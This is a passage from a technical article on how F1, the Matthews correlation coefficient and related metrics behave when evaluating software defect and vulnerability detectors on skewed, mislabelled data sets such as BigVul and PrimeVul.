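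Lavazza and Morasca (2022) qualify this criticism in *Comparing φ and the F-measure as performance metrics for software-related classifications*. On a single data set the number of negatives is fixed, so the number of false positives determines the number of true negatives, and F1 indirectly reflects all four counts. A comparison like the one between the first two rows therefore can't arise on a single data set, but the one between the first and third rows can, since both have ten positives and ten negatives.

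F1 also has no fixed value for guessing. If a detector flags each item at random with a probability equal to the prevalence, its precision, recall and F1 all equal the prevalence on average. Guessing at a different rate gives a different F1.

| Prevalence | F1 when flagging at the prevalence rate | F1 on a coin toss | F1 when flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
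| 96% | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.98 |

The example detector's F1 of 0.24 is at least twelve times what guessing achieves at 1% prevalence, though it looks poor next to an F1 of 0.60 on a balanced test set. A detector that flags everything in the balanced set would score higher than 0.60.

F1 also depends on which class a researcher calls positive. If "safe" becomes the positive class, the example detector's 9,405 true negatives become true positives, and its F1 rises from 0.24 to 0.97. Its MCC is 0.32 either way. Some researchers average the two F1 scores, which gives 0.61 here whichever class is positive. Chicco and Jurman consider that average biased and note that it is far from standard practice.

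Lavazza and Morasca show that a missed positive lowers F1 more than a false alarm does, by a factor of 2/F1 − 1. For the example detector, finding one more vulnerability raises F1 as much as removing about seven false alarms. For a detector with an F1 of 0.8, the factor is only 1.5. Lavazza and Morasca consider this extra weight on misses F1's one advantage, because in their view MCC treats both errors alike.

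Swapping FP and FN in the MCC formula doesn't change the result, but the two kinds of error don't affect MCC equally on a fixed set of functions with few positives. Finding one more vulnerability raises the example detector's MCC by 0.004, as much as removing about 13 false alarms. On skewed data, MCC can therefore give misses more weight relative to false alarms than F1 does.

### When most items are positive

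F1's faults are most serious when most examples are positive, as in BigCloneBench, where about 96% of the labelled pairs are clones. The next table shows three invented clone detectors on a test set of 10,000 pairs, 9,600 of them clones.

| Detector | Clones found (of 9,600) | Non-clones wrongly flagged (of 400) | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every pair a clone | 9,600 | 400 | 0.98 | 0 |
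| Flags most pairs | 9,408 | 320 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| Separates the classes well | 9,120 | 20 | 0.97 | 0.63 |

The detector that ignores the code has the highest F1 of the three, and the other two are practically tied. F1 would change on a subset of BigCloneBench with a different share of clones, so an F1 on clone detection means little without the share of clones in the test set.

Some defect data sets are just as lopsided. Lavazza and Morasca examined published results for a neural network that predicts defects in one project after learning from another. On the logging library Log4J, where 96% of modules are defective, the network had an F1 of 0.67, although flagging every module would have scored 0.98. The paper on the network didn't report MCC, but F1 and prevalence limit its possible values. For Log4J, MCC must lie between −0.19 and 0.20, so the network was at best slightly better than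 guessing. For the web template engine Velocity, where 66% of modules are defective, an F1 of 0.52 allows any MCC from −0.48 to 0.39.

Yao and Shepperd listed all 12,341 possible confusion matrices for 40 items to find the most misleading cases. One matrix has 35 true positives, 1 false positive, 4 false negatives and no true negatives. Its F1 is 0.93, but its MCC is −0.05. Its informedness, which is recall (35/39, or 0.90) minus the false positive rate (1/1), is −0.10.

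The matrix proves that a classifier with no skill can have an F1 near 1. It is much weaker evidence for Yao and Shepperd's description of the classifier as worse than chance, because it contains only one negative item. A classifier that flagged 90% of items at random would flag that item 90% of the time and produce a very similar matrix. A list of all possible matrices also doesn't show how often such cases occur in practice.

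A published experiment re-scored with MCC gives better evidence of the practical effect. Li and colleagues compared defect predictors in 2012 and concluded from F1 that CoForest, which also learns from unlabelled modules, was the best of four methods on five of six data sets. Lavazza and Morasca calculated MCC from the published precision and recall. The table below gives the values for CoForest and for Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method. The column for flagging every module as defective follows from the prevalence of defects.

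| Data set | Defective modules | F1 when flagging everything | CoForest F1 | CoForest MCC | Naive Bayes F1 | Naive Bayes MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JDT.Core | 54% | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| SWT | 25% | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Eclipse 2.0 | 39% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Eclipse 3.0 | 63% | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Xalan | 46% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
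| Lucene | 60% | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Naive Bayes has the higher MCC on all six. On three of them, flagging every module would have given a higher F1 than CoForest's. The method that ranked higher on F1 therefore got much of its score by flagging many modules.

### How often the choice of measure changes a result

Yao and Shepperd measured how often such reversals occur in published work. They found 38 refereed defect-prediction studies, published between 2012 and 2020, that reported both F1 and MCC. Using the studies' results tables, they compared every pair of classifiers tested on the same data. In 2,737 of the 12,471 comparisons (21.95%), one classifier had the higher F1 and the other had the higher MCC. Their earlier study, which covered eight papers and 4,017 comparisons, had found 23%.

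The reversals are concentrated among close results. Yao and Shepperd split the comparisons into thirds by the size of the F1 gap.

| F1 gap between the two classifiers | Comparisons | Reversed by MCC | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest third (under 0.031) | 4,080 | 1,364 | 33% |
| Middle third | 4,438 | 943 | 21% |
| Largest third | 3,953 | 430 | 11% |

The odds of a reversal are 0.50 in the smallest third of F1 differences and 0.12 in the largest, an odds ratio of 4.11. Yao and Shepperd conclude that a small F1 difference is "as likely as not" to be in the wrong direction, but this confuses odds with probability. Odds of 0.50 mean one reversal for every two agreements, a probability of one third.

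In 426 of the 2,737 reversals, the F1 gap was below 0.01, and a team choosing a detector has little reason to care about a gap that small. Yao and Shepperd reply that 24 of the 38 papers used significance tests, and that in their simulation, such a test detected gaps smaller than 0.01 on a data set of typical size. Researchers could therefore have reported these gaps as real differences, which is a good reason to count these reversals when judging what papers conclude. Without those 426 cases, 2,311 reversals remain, or 18.5% of all comparisons.

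The overall percentage is also less certain than Yao and Shepperd's 95% confidence interval of 21.9% to 22.0% suggests. The usual formula for 12,471 independent comparisons gives a wider interval, roughly 21.2% to 22.7%. The comparisons aren't independent, because many share classifiers and data sets, and four papers supply about half of them. The share in another sample of papers could be quite different.

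### Does a reversal mean that F1 is wrong?

Yao and Shepperd call the reversed results erroneous, which assumes that MCC gives the right answer. The number of reversals can't establish this, because it would be the same if F1 were right and MCC wrong. The case against F1 depends on the arguments about guessing and true negatives, which are strongest when many items are positive.

For example, suppose two detectors scan the same 10,000 functions as before, 100 of which are vulnerable. The "broad" detector is the example detector with its threshold lowered to give a false positive rate of 20%.

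| | Functions flagged | Flaws found (of 100) | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad detector | 2,075 | 95 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Narrow detector | 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Both detectors are better than chance, so F1's lack of a fixed value for guessing doesn't explain the disagreement. A team with time for 100 reviews would choose the narrow detector, which has the higher F1, while a team that must find nearly every flaw would choose the broad one, which has the higher MCC. Neither measure accounts for the effort a review takes or the harm a missed flaw does. Yao and Shepperd acknowledge that their study assumes the two types of error are equally serious.

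Money saved could serve as an outside standard, but the 2021 study of defect prediction and cost found no measure that generally tracked it.

MCC's advantage over F1 is clearer for results below chance, which can't be identified from an F1 score alone. Of the 25,467 results that Yao and Shepperd collected, 592 (2.3%) had a negative MCC. A negative MCC means that the classifier flagged sound components at a higher rate than defective ones, though some of these results may be chance variation around zero.

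### When F1 is a reasonable choice

F1 comes from information retrieval, where researchers measure how well a search finds relevant documents. It ignores true negatives, which in this setting are the irrelevant pages a search engine correctly leaves out. This is sensible because nobody can count these hundreds of millions of pages exactly, and the number doesn't matter to the person searching.

Some code tasks have no natural count of true negatives, which MCC requires. If an AI reviewer reads a repository and lists the bugs it finds, a researcher could count every function without a warning as a true negative, or every line, and would get different totals. Precision, recall and F1 need only the correct reports, the false ones and the missed bugs.

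Yao and Shepperd argue that defect prediction is different, because the components are countable and a manager can spend less effort testing those that a classifier correctly labels defect-free. The same argument applies to a vulnerability detector that judges a fixed list of functions.

True negatives have little effect on MCC when positives are rare. Lavazza and Morasca prove that, for a given precision and recall, MCC approaches √(precision × recall) as prevalence falls towards 0. For the example detector this limit is √(0.139 × 0.80) = 0.33, close to its actual MCC of 0.32. At low prevalence, MCC is therefore nearly the geometric mean of precision and recall, while F1 is their harmonic mean, which is closer to the smaller number. This makes F1 lower than MCC when precision and recall are far apart, as they are for the broad detector.

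When positives are rare, F1 and MCC both combine precision and recall, so they usually rank detectors in the same order if the F1 gap is large enough. Lavazza and Morasca calculated how large the gap must be to guarantee agreement. A classifier is certain to have a higher MCC than one with an F1 of 0.60 if its own F1 is above 0.66 at 5% prevalence, or above 0.78 at 50%. By the same formula, the threshold at 1% prevalence is still about 0.66, so rarity reduces the disagreement but doesn't remove it.

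Lavazza and Morasca conclude that researchers should use F1 only when positives are very rare, and always report the prevalence with it. They see MCC as a useful alternative in every case. For a skewed vulnerability benchmark, switching from F1 to MCC will usually change fewer conclusions than the 22% figure suggests, because that figure comes from defect data sets, where positives are often much more common.

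### More than two classes

Some models sort code into several classes, such as safe, memory flaw and injection flaw. MCC has a version for this. Let s be the number of items, c the number classified correctly, tₖ the true number in class k and pₖ the number that the model assigns to it:

MCC = (c × s − Σ pₖtₖ) / √[(s² − Σ pₖ²)(s² − Σ tₖ²)]

Suppose 80 of 100 functions are safe, 10 have memory flaws and 10 have injection flaws. If a model predicts 80, 10 and 10 functions for these classes and classifies 84 of the 100 correctly, its MCC is (8,400 − 6,600) / 3,400 = 0.53. A model that calls every function safe has an accuracy of 0.80, but its MCC is again 0/0, which counts as 0 by the same convention. With more than two classes, the maximum MCC is still 1, but the minimum lies between −1 and 0, depending on the true distribution of the classes.

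## When does the Matthews correlation coefficient mislead?

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) misleads when readers treat it as a property of the detector alone, because it also depends on how common vulnerable code is in the test set, the decision threshold and the accuracy of the labels. It has a wide margin of error when the test set contains few vulnerable functions. MCC also does not account for how serious a missed flaw or a false alarm is, so the threshold with the highest MCC can be a poor choice in practice.

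### How prevalence enters MCC

Let p be the prevalence, r the recall and f the false positive rate. The share of functions that the detector flags, q, is then

q = p × r + (1 − p) × f

In these terms, the covariance of the flags and the true labels is p × r − p × q. Substituting the formula for q turns this into p(1 − p)(r − f), where r − f is informedness, J. Dividing by the two standard deviations, √(p(1 − p)) and √(q(1 − q)), gives

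MCC = J × √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))]

J depends only on the detector and its threshold, while the square root also depends on the test set. A product such as p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half and shrinks towards 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. MCC is therefore lower than J when the share of vulnerable functions is further from 50% than the share of flagged functions. In the next table, the example detector's recall stays at 80% and its false positive rate at 5%, so J is 0.75 in every row.

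| Prevalence | Share flagged | Square root | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.5% | 1.01 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 12.5% | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| 1% | 5.75% | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 0.2% | 5.15% | 0.20 | 0.15 |

*Mind your prevalence!* (Guesné, Hanser and colleagues, 2024) describes the curve of MCC against prevalence as umbrella-shaped. For the example detector, MCC peaks at 0.77 when 35% of functions are vulnerable and falls to 0 as prevalence approaches 0% or 100%. The fall at low prevalence comes entirely from false alarms. A detector with the same recall and no false alarms would have an MCC of 0.89 at 1% prevalence.

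Comparing MCCs from different papers is risky. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) illustrates the problem with two invented classifiers.

| | Recall | False positive rate | MCC at 50% prevalence | MCC at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Classifier B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

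B is better on both rates and has the higher MCC on either data set. But if one paper tests A on balanced data and another tests B at 5% prevalence, a reader who compares the reported MCCs, 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B, will pick the worse classifier. Chicco and colleagues, who otherwise favour MCC, recommend comparing such results by informedness, which is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. This works only if the two data sets contain similar items. If one paper's safe functions are much easier to recognise than the other's, informedness will mislead too.

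A low MCC is also weak evidence that a classifier is guessing. In another of their examples, about one case in 1,000 is positive, and a test finds 99% of the positive cases with a false positive rate of 5%. Informedness is 0.94, but MCC is only 0.14 because just 2% of the flagged cases are positive. That is still 19 times the rate among all cases, and only about one in 95,000 of the cases the test clears is positive.

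The opposite can happen when nearly everything is positive. One of their confusion matrices has 90,000 true positives, no false negatives, 10 false positives and one true negative. The classifier recognises only one of the 11 negatives, so its informedness is 0.09, yet its MCC is 0.30. That is close to the 0.32 of the example detector, which separates the classes far better. If the classifier had missed that one negative too, it would have flagged everything, and its MCC would count as 0.

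### The threshold and the cost of a missed flaw

At the stricter threshold, which has a false positive rate of 0.5%, the example detector finds 46 of the 100 vulnerable functions instead of 80, so its informedness drops from 0.75 to 0.455. But the detector now flags 0.96% of functions, almost exactly the share that are vulnerable, so the square root rises from 0.43 to 1.02. MCC rises from 0.32 to 0.46.

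Whether the stricter threshold is better for a team depends on how much harm a missed flaw does. The next table measures that harm as the number of false alarms that would be equally harmful. At the usual threshold the detector misses 20 flaws and raises 495 false alarms, and at the stricter one it misses 54 and raises 50.

| Cost of a missed flaw | Total cost, usual threshold | Total cost, stricter threshold | Total cost of flagging nothing |
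|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 515 | 104 | 100 |
| 5 | 595 | 320 | 500 |
| 13 | 755 | 752 | 1,300 |
| 20 | 895 | 1,130 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 2,495 | 5,450 | 10,000 |

The stricter threshold misses 34 more flaws and raises 445 fewer false alarms, so the two thresholds are equally good when a missed flaw is as bad as 445 / 34, or about 13, false alarms. If a missed flaw is as bad as 20 false alarms, the usual threshold is better by the equivalent of 235 false alarms, although its MCC is much lower. Including the time reviewers spend on real flaws raises the break-even point only from 13 to 14.

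The extra weight that MCC gives to misses changes with the threshold. At the usual threshold, finding one more flaw is worth 13 false alarms, which matches the break-even cost only by coincidence. At the stricter threshold, it is worth only about three. A team that tunes its threshold for MCC therefore accepts a trade-off between misses and false alarms that it didn't choose.

With the normal score distributions assumed for the example detector, MCC is highest, at 0.47, when the false positive rate is about 0.3% and the detector finds about 40 of the 100 flaws. If missing a flaw is as bad as raising 20 false alarms, the errors at that threshold are equivalent to about 1,240 false alarms. This total is lowest, at about 840, when the false positive rate is about 3% and the detector finds 73 flaws, but MCC is only 0.37 at that threshold.

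### Expected cost

Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, argues that researchers should report the cost itself. Expected cost is the average cost per item. If a missed flaw costs c times as much as a false alarm and correct decisions cost nothing, it is

expected cost = c × p × (1 − recall) + (1 − p) × false positive rate

When c is 20, the example detector's expected cost per function at its usual threshold is 20 × 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0895, which is the table's 895 divided by 10,000 functions. When c is 1, expected cost equals the error rate, which is one minus accuracy.

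The raw cost is hard to judge, so Ferrer divides it by the cost of the cheapest policy that ignores the input. With c at 20 and 1% prevalence, that policy is to flag nothing, which costs 0.20 per function. The normalised cost is 0.448 at the usual threshold and 0.565 at the stricter one. A value above 1 means the team would save money by ignoring the detector.

A researcher can measure recall and the false positive rate on any test set with enough functions of both kinds, then use the prevalence that the team expects in its own code in the formula. If one function in 500 is vulnerable and c is still 20, the normalised cost is 1.45 at the usual threshold and 0.66 at the stricter one. The usual threshold, which had the lower cost at 1% prevalence, is now worse than having no detector. The break-even cost of a missed flaw rises from 13 false alarms to 66.

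Ferrer also objects to the square root in the MCC formula because it raises the scores of classifiers that make lopsided decisions. In Ferrer's view, how often a classifier makes a particular decision is neither good nor bad in itself. In one comparison on 1,000 items, half of them positive, one classifier gets 225 items of each class wrong, while another finds only 50 of the 500 positives but raises no false alarms. Both have an informedness of 0.10, but MCC is 0.10 for the first and 0.23 for the second.

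MCC's higher ranking of the second classifier can reasonably be defended here. All 50 of the second classifier's flags are right, compared with only 55% of the first's, so a reviewer with little time would want the second. Expected cost can produce the same ranking if it weights false alarms more heavily, and readers can then see that assumption and disagree with it.

The practical obstacle is choosing c. Ferrer suggests setting it with experts in the task, and notes that speech researchers already do this in evaluations of speaker verification and language recognition. Security teams may find it harder, because one missed flaw might be harmless and another might expose every customer's data. But in a yes/no task, normalised cost depends on c and the prevalence p only through c × p / (1 − p). A researcher who can't settle on one value of this quantity can report the cost over a range of values,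 as the table above does for c.

### When the labels are wrong

The discussion so far has assumed correct labels. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated the effect of label errors. Label errors that are independent of the classifier's own errors make it look worse than it is, while errors on the same items make it look better, because the classifier and the labels agree on the same wrong answer.

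One of Foody's examples has 1,000 items, 100 of them truly positive, and a classifier with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2. Its true MCC is 0.41. If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, the measured MCC is 0.26 when the label errors are independent of the classifier's errors, and 0.73 when the classifier also misclassifies every mislabeled item.

When positives are rare, far fewer label errors are enough to distort the result. Suppose the test set for the example detector wrongly labels 99 of the 9,900 safe functions (1%) as vulnerable.

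| | Apparent true positives | Apparent false positives | Apparent recall | Apparent MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 80 | 495 | 80% | 0.32 |
| 99 wrong labels, independent of the detector | 85 | 490 | 43% | 0.23 |
| 99 wrong labels, all on functions the detector flags | 179 | 396 | 90% | 0.52 |

The detector and its flags are the same in all three rows. Independent errors halve its apparent recall because it correctly leaves most of the mislabelled functions unflagged. The last row could arise if a detector was trained on data with the same labelling mistakes. For example, it might learn to recognise code that security patches tend to touch, whether or not the code was vulnerable. Zhang and Chen found that 19% of the "vulnerable" labels they checked were wrong, so both kinds of error are plausible.

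In the most extreme simulation, Foody tested a classifier that did no better than chance against labels that were 30% wrong, with errors in the same places as the classifier's, and its apparent MCC reached 0.65. Label errors also distort informedness, recall and the false positive rate, and make even these measures change with prevalence, so switching from MCC to informedness doesn't help. If researchers know how often the labels are wrong and the errors are independent, simple formulas recover the true values, but shared errors are harder to correct.

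### The margin of error

MCC calculated on a sample of functions is an estimate, but papers usually report it without a margin of error. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (Itaya, Tamura and colleagues, 2024) gives two ways to calculate a confidence interval. The "simple" method combines the random variation expected in the four counts with how much MCC changes when each count changes slightly. The other method applies Fisher's z transformation, ½ ln[(1 + MCC) / (1 − MCC)], calculates the interval on that scale and converts it back. This keeps the interval between −1 and 1 and allows it to be asymmetric, as the sampling distribution of MCC often is.

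For the example detector at the usual threshold, the simple method gives a 95% interval of 0.28 to 0.36. At the stricter threshold the interval is 0.38 to 0.55, twice as wide because it depends on only 46 true positives and 50 false alarms. If the detector had the same rates as at the usual threshold on a test set of 1,000 functions, 10 of them vulnerable, Fisher's method would give an interval of about 0.18 to 0.45.

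On Asterisk, CodeBERT found four of nine vulnerable functions and raised one false alarm, for an MCC of 0.60. Finding one more would have raised the MCC to 0.68, and finding one fewer would have lowered it to 0.50. The simple method gives an interval of 0.31 to 0.88, and Fisher's method gives 0.23 to 0.81. Both methods rely on large samples, so both intervals are rough with only nine vulnerable functions, but they show that this test couldn't distinguish a mediocre detector from an excellent one.

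Adding safe functions to a test set barely narrows the interval if the number of vulnerable ones stays the same. The intervals also assume that every function is an independent draw. Functions from one project often share authors, style and libraries, so the true uncertainty about how a detector would do on other projects is probably larger.

Comparing two detectors needs a different calculation, because researchers usually run both on the same functions. Detectors that agree on most functions tend to do well or badly together, so the difference between their MCCs can be reliable even when their separate intervals overlap. Each function has one of eight possible outcomes, depending on whether it is vulnerable and whether each detector flags it. Itaya and colleagues calculate the interval for the difference from the share of functions with each outcome. Researchers therefore need to publish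 each detector's decision on each function, because two separate confusion matrices don't show where the detectors agreed.

### Should MCC replace ROC AUC?

Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, argue that MCC should become the standard measure for yes/no classification in every scientific field. Their two main objections to AUC are that it doesn't measure precision or the share of unflagged items that are really negative, and that it counts parts of the ROC plot where the classifier gets more than half of each class wrong.

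Their main argument for MCC is that a high value guarantees high values for four rates: recall, the share of negatives that the classifier clears, precision, and the share of unflagged items that are negative. A formula in the 2021 paper implies that each rate is at least MCC², so the guarantee weakens as MCC falls. An MCC of 0.9 guarantees that all four rates are at least 0.81, but an MCC of 0.46, like that of the example detector at its stricter threshold, guarantees only 0.21.

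Chicco and Jurman simulated about 70,000 classification tasks, with prevalences from 5% to 50%, to show that AUC and MCC can disagree. The two measures had a correlation of 0.93 overall and 0.80 among classifiers that beat chance on both. When AUC was close to 1, MCC ranged from about 0.2 to 1. On three sets of medical records, AUC was 0.78, 0.88 and 0.66, while MCC was between 0.13 and 0.14 on all three.

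They calculated every MCC at a threshold of 0.5. If a ranking has an AUC of exactly 1, some threshold separates the classes perfectly and gives an MCC of 1. At the prevalences they simulated, a very low MCC beside a nearly perfect AUC must therefore come mainly from a badly placed threshold. That is a serious fault if the classifier will be deployed at 0.5, but moving the threshold fixes it, so a low MCC at 0.5 doesn't show that the model itself is poor.

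*Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* (Li, 2024) makes the opposite recommendation, based on which measure changes least when prevalence changes. Li used records of 6,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, 45% of whom reoffended. Li made 156 data sets of the same size, with prevalences from 8% to 83%, by dropping some records at random and repeating others. Li then used each measure to rank five machine-learning models and a random guesser on each data set.

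AUC gave the most stable rankings. The variance of a model's rank across the 156 sets was 0.11 to 0.42 under AUC, 0.59 to 1.25 under MCC, and 1.26 to 2.21 under F1. Li attributes AUC's stability to the fact that it uses every threshold, and found that averaging other measures over more thresholds usually made them more stable too.

A steady measure can still be a poor one. In the study, accuracy ranked four of the five models more steadily than MCC did, although accuracy is a poor guide when one class is rare. The comparison also put MCC at a disadvantage, because Li calculated it at a threshold of 0.5, where the models flagged almost nobody at the lowest prevalences. Repeated records could have ended up in both the training and test data, which would favour models that memorise. The lowest prevalence, 8%, is still eight times that of the example data set, so the study doesn't show how the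 measures compare when vulnerabilities are as rare as in real code.

The two papers disagree partly because their aims differ. Chicco and Jurman judge a fixed set of decisions on one data set, assuming a threshold of 0.5 and two equally important classes. If one class matters more, they accept that other measures may suit better, but they would still report MCC. Li wants to measure the model itself, whatever the prevalence, and regards precision as a property of a particular set of results rather than of the model. A developer choosing between models before anyone has set a threshold is closer to Li's situation, while a team that has fixed its threshold and tested on code like its own is closer to Chicco and Jurman's.

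Choosing by AUC can give the wrong answer in the first case because ROC curves can cross, and choosing by MCC can do so in the second because a missed flaw may matter much more or less than the weight MCC gives it.

### Balanced MCC and SoftMCC

Guesné and colleagues, who work on models that predict the properties of chemicals, propose removing the effect of prevalence by calculating MCC as if half the items were positive:

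balanced MCC = J / √[1 − (recall + false positive rate − 1)²]

In one of their invented examples, a model has a recall of 0.68 and a false positive rate of 0.15 on 2,000 chemicals, 60% of them positive. Excluding the 1,000 chemicals that the model isn't suited to raises recall to 0.71 and lowers the false positive rate to 0.11, but 90% of the remaining chemicals are positive. MCC falls from 0.52 to 0.38 although both rates have improved, while balanced MCC rises from 0.54 to 0.61.

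Balanced MCC allows fairer comparisons across data sets, but it can be a bad guide to thresholds when positives are rare. For the example detector, it is 0.76 at the usual threshold and 0.54 at the stricter one, whatever the actual prevalence. If one function in 500 is vulnerable and a missed flaw is as bad as 20 false alarms, the usual threshold is worse than flagging nothing, yet it has the higher balanced MCC. The same method can adjust MCC to any prevalence, and the prevalence expected in the code a team will scan is more useful for choosing a threshold than the 50% that balanced MCC assumes.

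*SoftMCC* (Canay, 2026) tries to remove the threshold instead. The metric adds up predicted probabilities rather than counting decisions, as MCC does. A vulnerable function with a predicted probability of 0.9 adds 0.9 to the true positives and 0.1 to the false negatives. Suppose two vulnerable functions get probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and two safe ones get 0.3 and 0.2. The totals are 1.3 true positives, 0.7 false negatives, 0.5 false positives and 1.5 true negatives, and the usual formula gives a SoftMCC of 0.40. Ordinary MCC would be 0.58 at a threshold of 0.5 and 1 at a threshold of 0.35.

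If every probability is 0 or 1, SoftMCC equals MCC. If the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, it equals the Brier skill score, which measures how much the predictions reduce squared error compared with always predicting the prevalence. Canay points out that SoftMCC and the Brier skill score can also match when the probabilities aren't calibrated.

Canay tested SoftMCC for choosing between models on 18 imbalanced tabular data sets, none of them source code. He used each of seven measures to rank the same five models on 12 different splits of each data set. SoftMCC's rankings were the most repeatable, with a mean agreement of 0.66 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, compared with 0.41 to 0.52 for the other measures. But the models chosen with SoftMCC were no better on unseen test data, where their mean MCC was 0.558, compared with 0.553 to 0.564 for models chosen with the other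 measures.

SoftMCC still changes with prevalence, and poor calibration can keep it low. De Wachter and colleagues tested a badly calibrated model whose average prediction was 0.35 when the true rate was 0.005. SoftMCC can't exceed 0.10 for that model, even if the model ranks every vulnerable function above every safe one.

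## How do vulnerability detectors score when the test data are as skewed as real code?

Detectors score far worse on realistic data than on older benchmarks. Five fine-tuned models had F1 scores of 0.63 to 0.68 on BigVul, where about 5.6% of functions are vulnerable. On PrimeVul, where about 3% are, the same five scored 0.18 to 0.21, even after training on PrimeVul. The lower prevalence explains only part of the drop, because the older data also contain many wrong labels and some copied functions.

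### The main data sets

Devign contains functions from two C projects, FFmpeg and QEMU. BigVul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul draw on many projects and take their vulnerable functions from commits that fixed publicly recorded vulnerabilities.

| Data set | Vulnerable functions | Share of all functions | Vulnerable labels that reviewers judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign (CodeXGLUE version) | 12,460 | 46% | 24% |
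| BigVul | 10,900 | about 5.6% | 25% |
| DiverseVul | 18,945 | about 5.7% | 60% |
| PrimeVul | 6,968 | 3.0% | 86% to 92% |
| VulValidate merged set | 15,890 | 3.0% | 90% to 92% |
| RevisitVD's newer set | 646 | 2.5% | not checked |

The shares for BigVul and DiverseVul are calculated from the scores that Zhang and Chen published for detectors on those sets. The reviewers' figures mostly come from samples of 50 to 100 functions, and they depend on what counts as vulnerable. In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023), Croft and colleagues judged 80% of the labels in their Devign sample correct, while Ding and colleagues found only 24% correct. Ding's team counted a function only if it was a security risk by itself, whereas Croft's team also counted functions that call a vulnerable one.

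Zhang and Chen avoided some of this disagreement by running attacks on the code. They confirmed 92% of the vulnerable labels in PrimeVul and overturned 1%, but in BigVul they confirmed 40% and overturned 43%. They then corrected the labels of BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul, merged the three and removed exact duplicates. The resulting set has 537,591 functions, more than a third of them from Linux and Chrome.

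Papers still report high scores on the older datasets. In *Leveraging Self-Paced Learning for Software Vulnerability Detection*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported an F1 of 0.89 on BigVul, but they also found nine functions in it that were labelled vulnerable although the fixing commit had not changed their code.

### An early warning about labels

Vulnerability prediction scores had collapsed in a similar way before language models became common. *The Importance of Accounting for Real-World Labelling When Predicting Software Vulnerabilities* (Jimenez, Rwemalika and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,898 vulnerabilities in 74 releases of the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and Wireshark. Earlier studies had trained their models with labels that included flaws nobody had discovered by the time of the release, when a developer would have had to treat the affected files as safe.

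When Jimenez and colleagues trained detectors using only the vulnerabilities developers knew about at each release, the mean MCC fell from 0.77 to 0.08 on Linux, from 0.65 to 0.22 on OpenSSL and from 0.43 to 0.10 on Wireshark. The test code was equally skewed in both settings, so the skew can't explain the drop.

### PrimeVul and the Vulnerability Detection Score

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul from four older collections, including BigVul and DiverseVul, and changed three things. They removed duplicates, including those that differed only in spacing. They labelled a function vulnerable only if it was the sole function that a security fix changed, or if the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database identified it. They trained on the oldest 80% of the data and tested on the newest 10%, keeping functions from the same commit in the same split.

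The older datasets needed these changes. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul and 18.9% of those in CVEfixes also appeared in the training data, compared with only 0.6% in Devign. Random splitting can also put a patched function in the training set and its older, vulnerable version in the test set.

The study also introduced the Vulnerability Detection Score (VD-S), the share of vulnerable functions that a detector misses when its threshold is set to keep the false positive rate at or below 0.5%. A lower score is better. The example detector finds 46% of vulnerable functions at that rate, so its VD-S is 54%.

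| Model | F1, trained and tested on BigVul | F1, trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | F1, trained and tested on PrimeVul | VD-S on BigVul | VD-S on PrimeVul, trained on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 77% | 90% |
| CodeBERT | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 82% | 89% |
| UniXcoder | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 62% | 89% |
| StarCoder2 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 69% | 90% |
| CodeGen2.5 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 62% | 92% |

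When Ding and colleagues tested the BigVul-trained StarCoder2 on PrimeVul instead of BigVul, its F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.03, but its accuracy rose from 96.2% to 97.1%. Accuracy also rose for the other four models, so reporting accuracy alone would have hidden the drop.

F1 can also hide differences that matter to a team with little time for false alarms. On BigVul, CodeBERT and UniXcoder differ by less than 0.03 in F1, but at the strict threshold CodeBERT misses 82% of the flaws and UniXcoder 62%.

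A false positive rate of 0.5% is still high for real code. On the PrimeVul test set, it means 126 false alarms. StarCoder2 finds about 72 vulnerable functions at that rate, so about 36% of the functions it flags are vulnerable. If one function in 500 were vulnerable, the same rates would give a precision of 4%.

### What caused the falls in score?

Ding and colleagues changed prevalence, labels, duplicates and the split together, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed. Simple calculations and other studies help separate these effects.

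If 5.6% of the BigVul test functions are vulnerable, StarCoder2's published scores imply that it found about 73% of them with a false positive rate of 2.4%. With the same two rates, PrimeVul's lower test prevalence of 2.7% would reduce its F1 from 0.68 to about 0.56. Its actual F1 on PrimeVul was a further 0.38 lower after training on PrimeVul and 0.53 lower after training on BigVul. VD-S also got worse for every model, which a change in prevalence alone can't cause.

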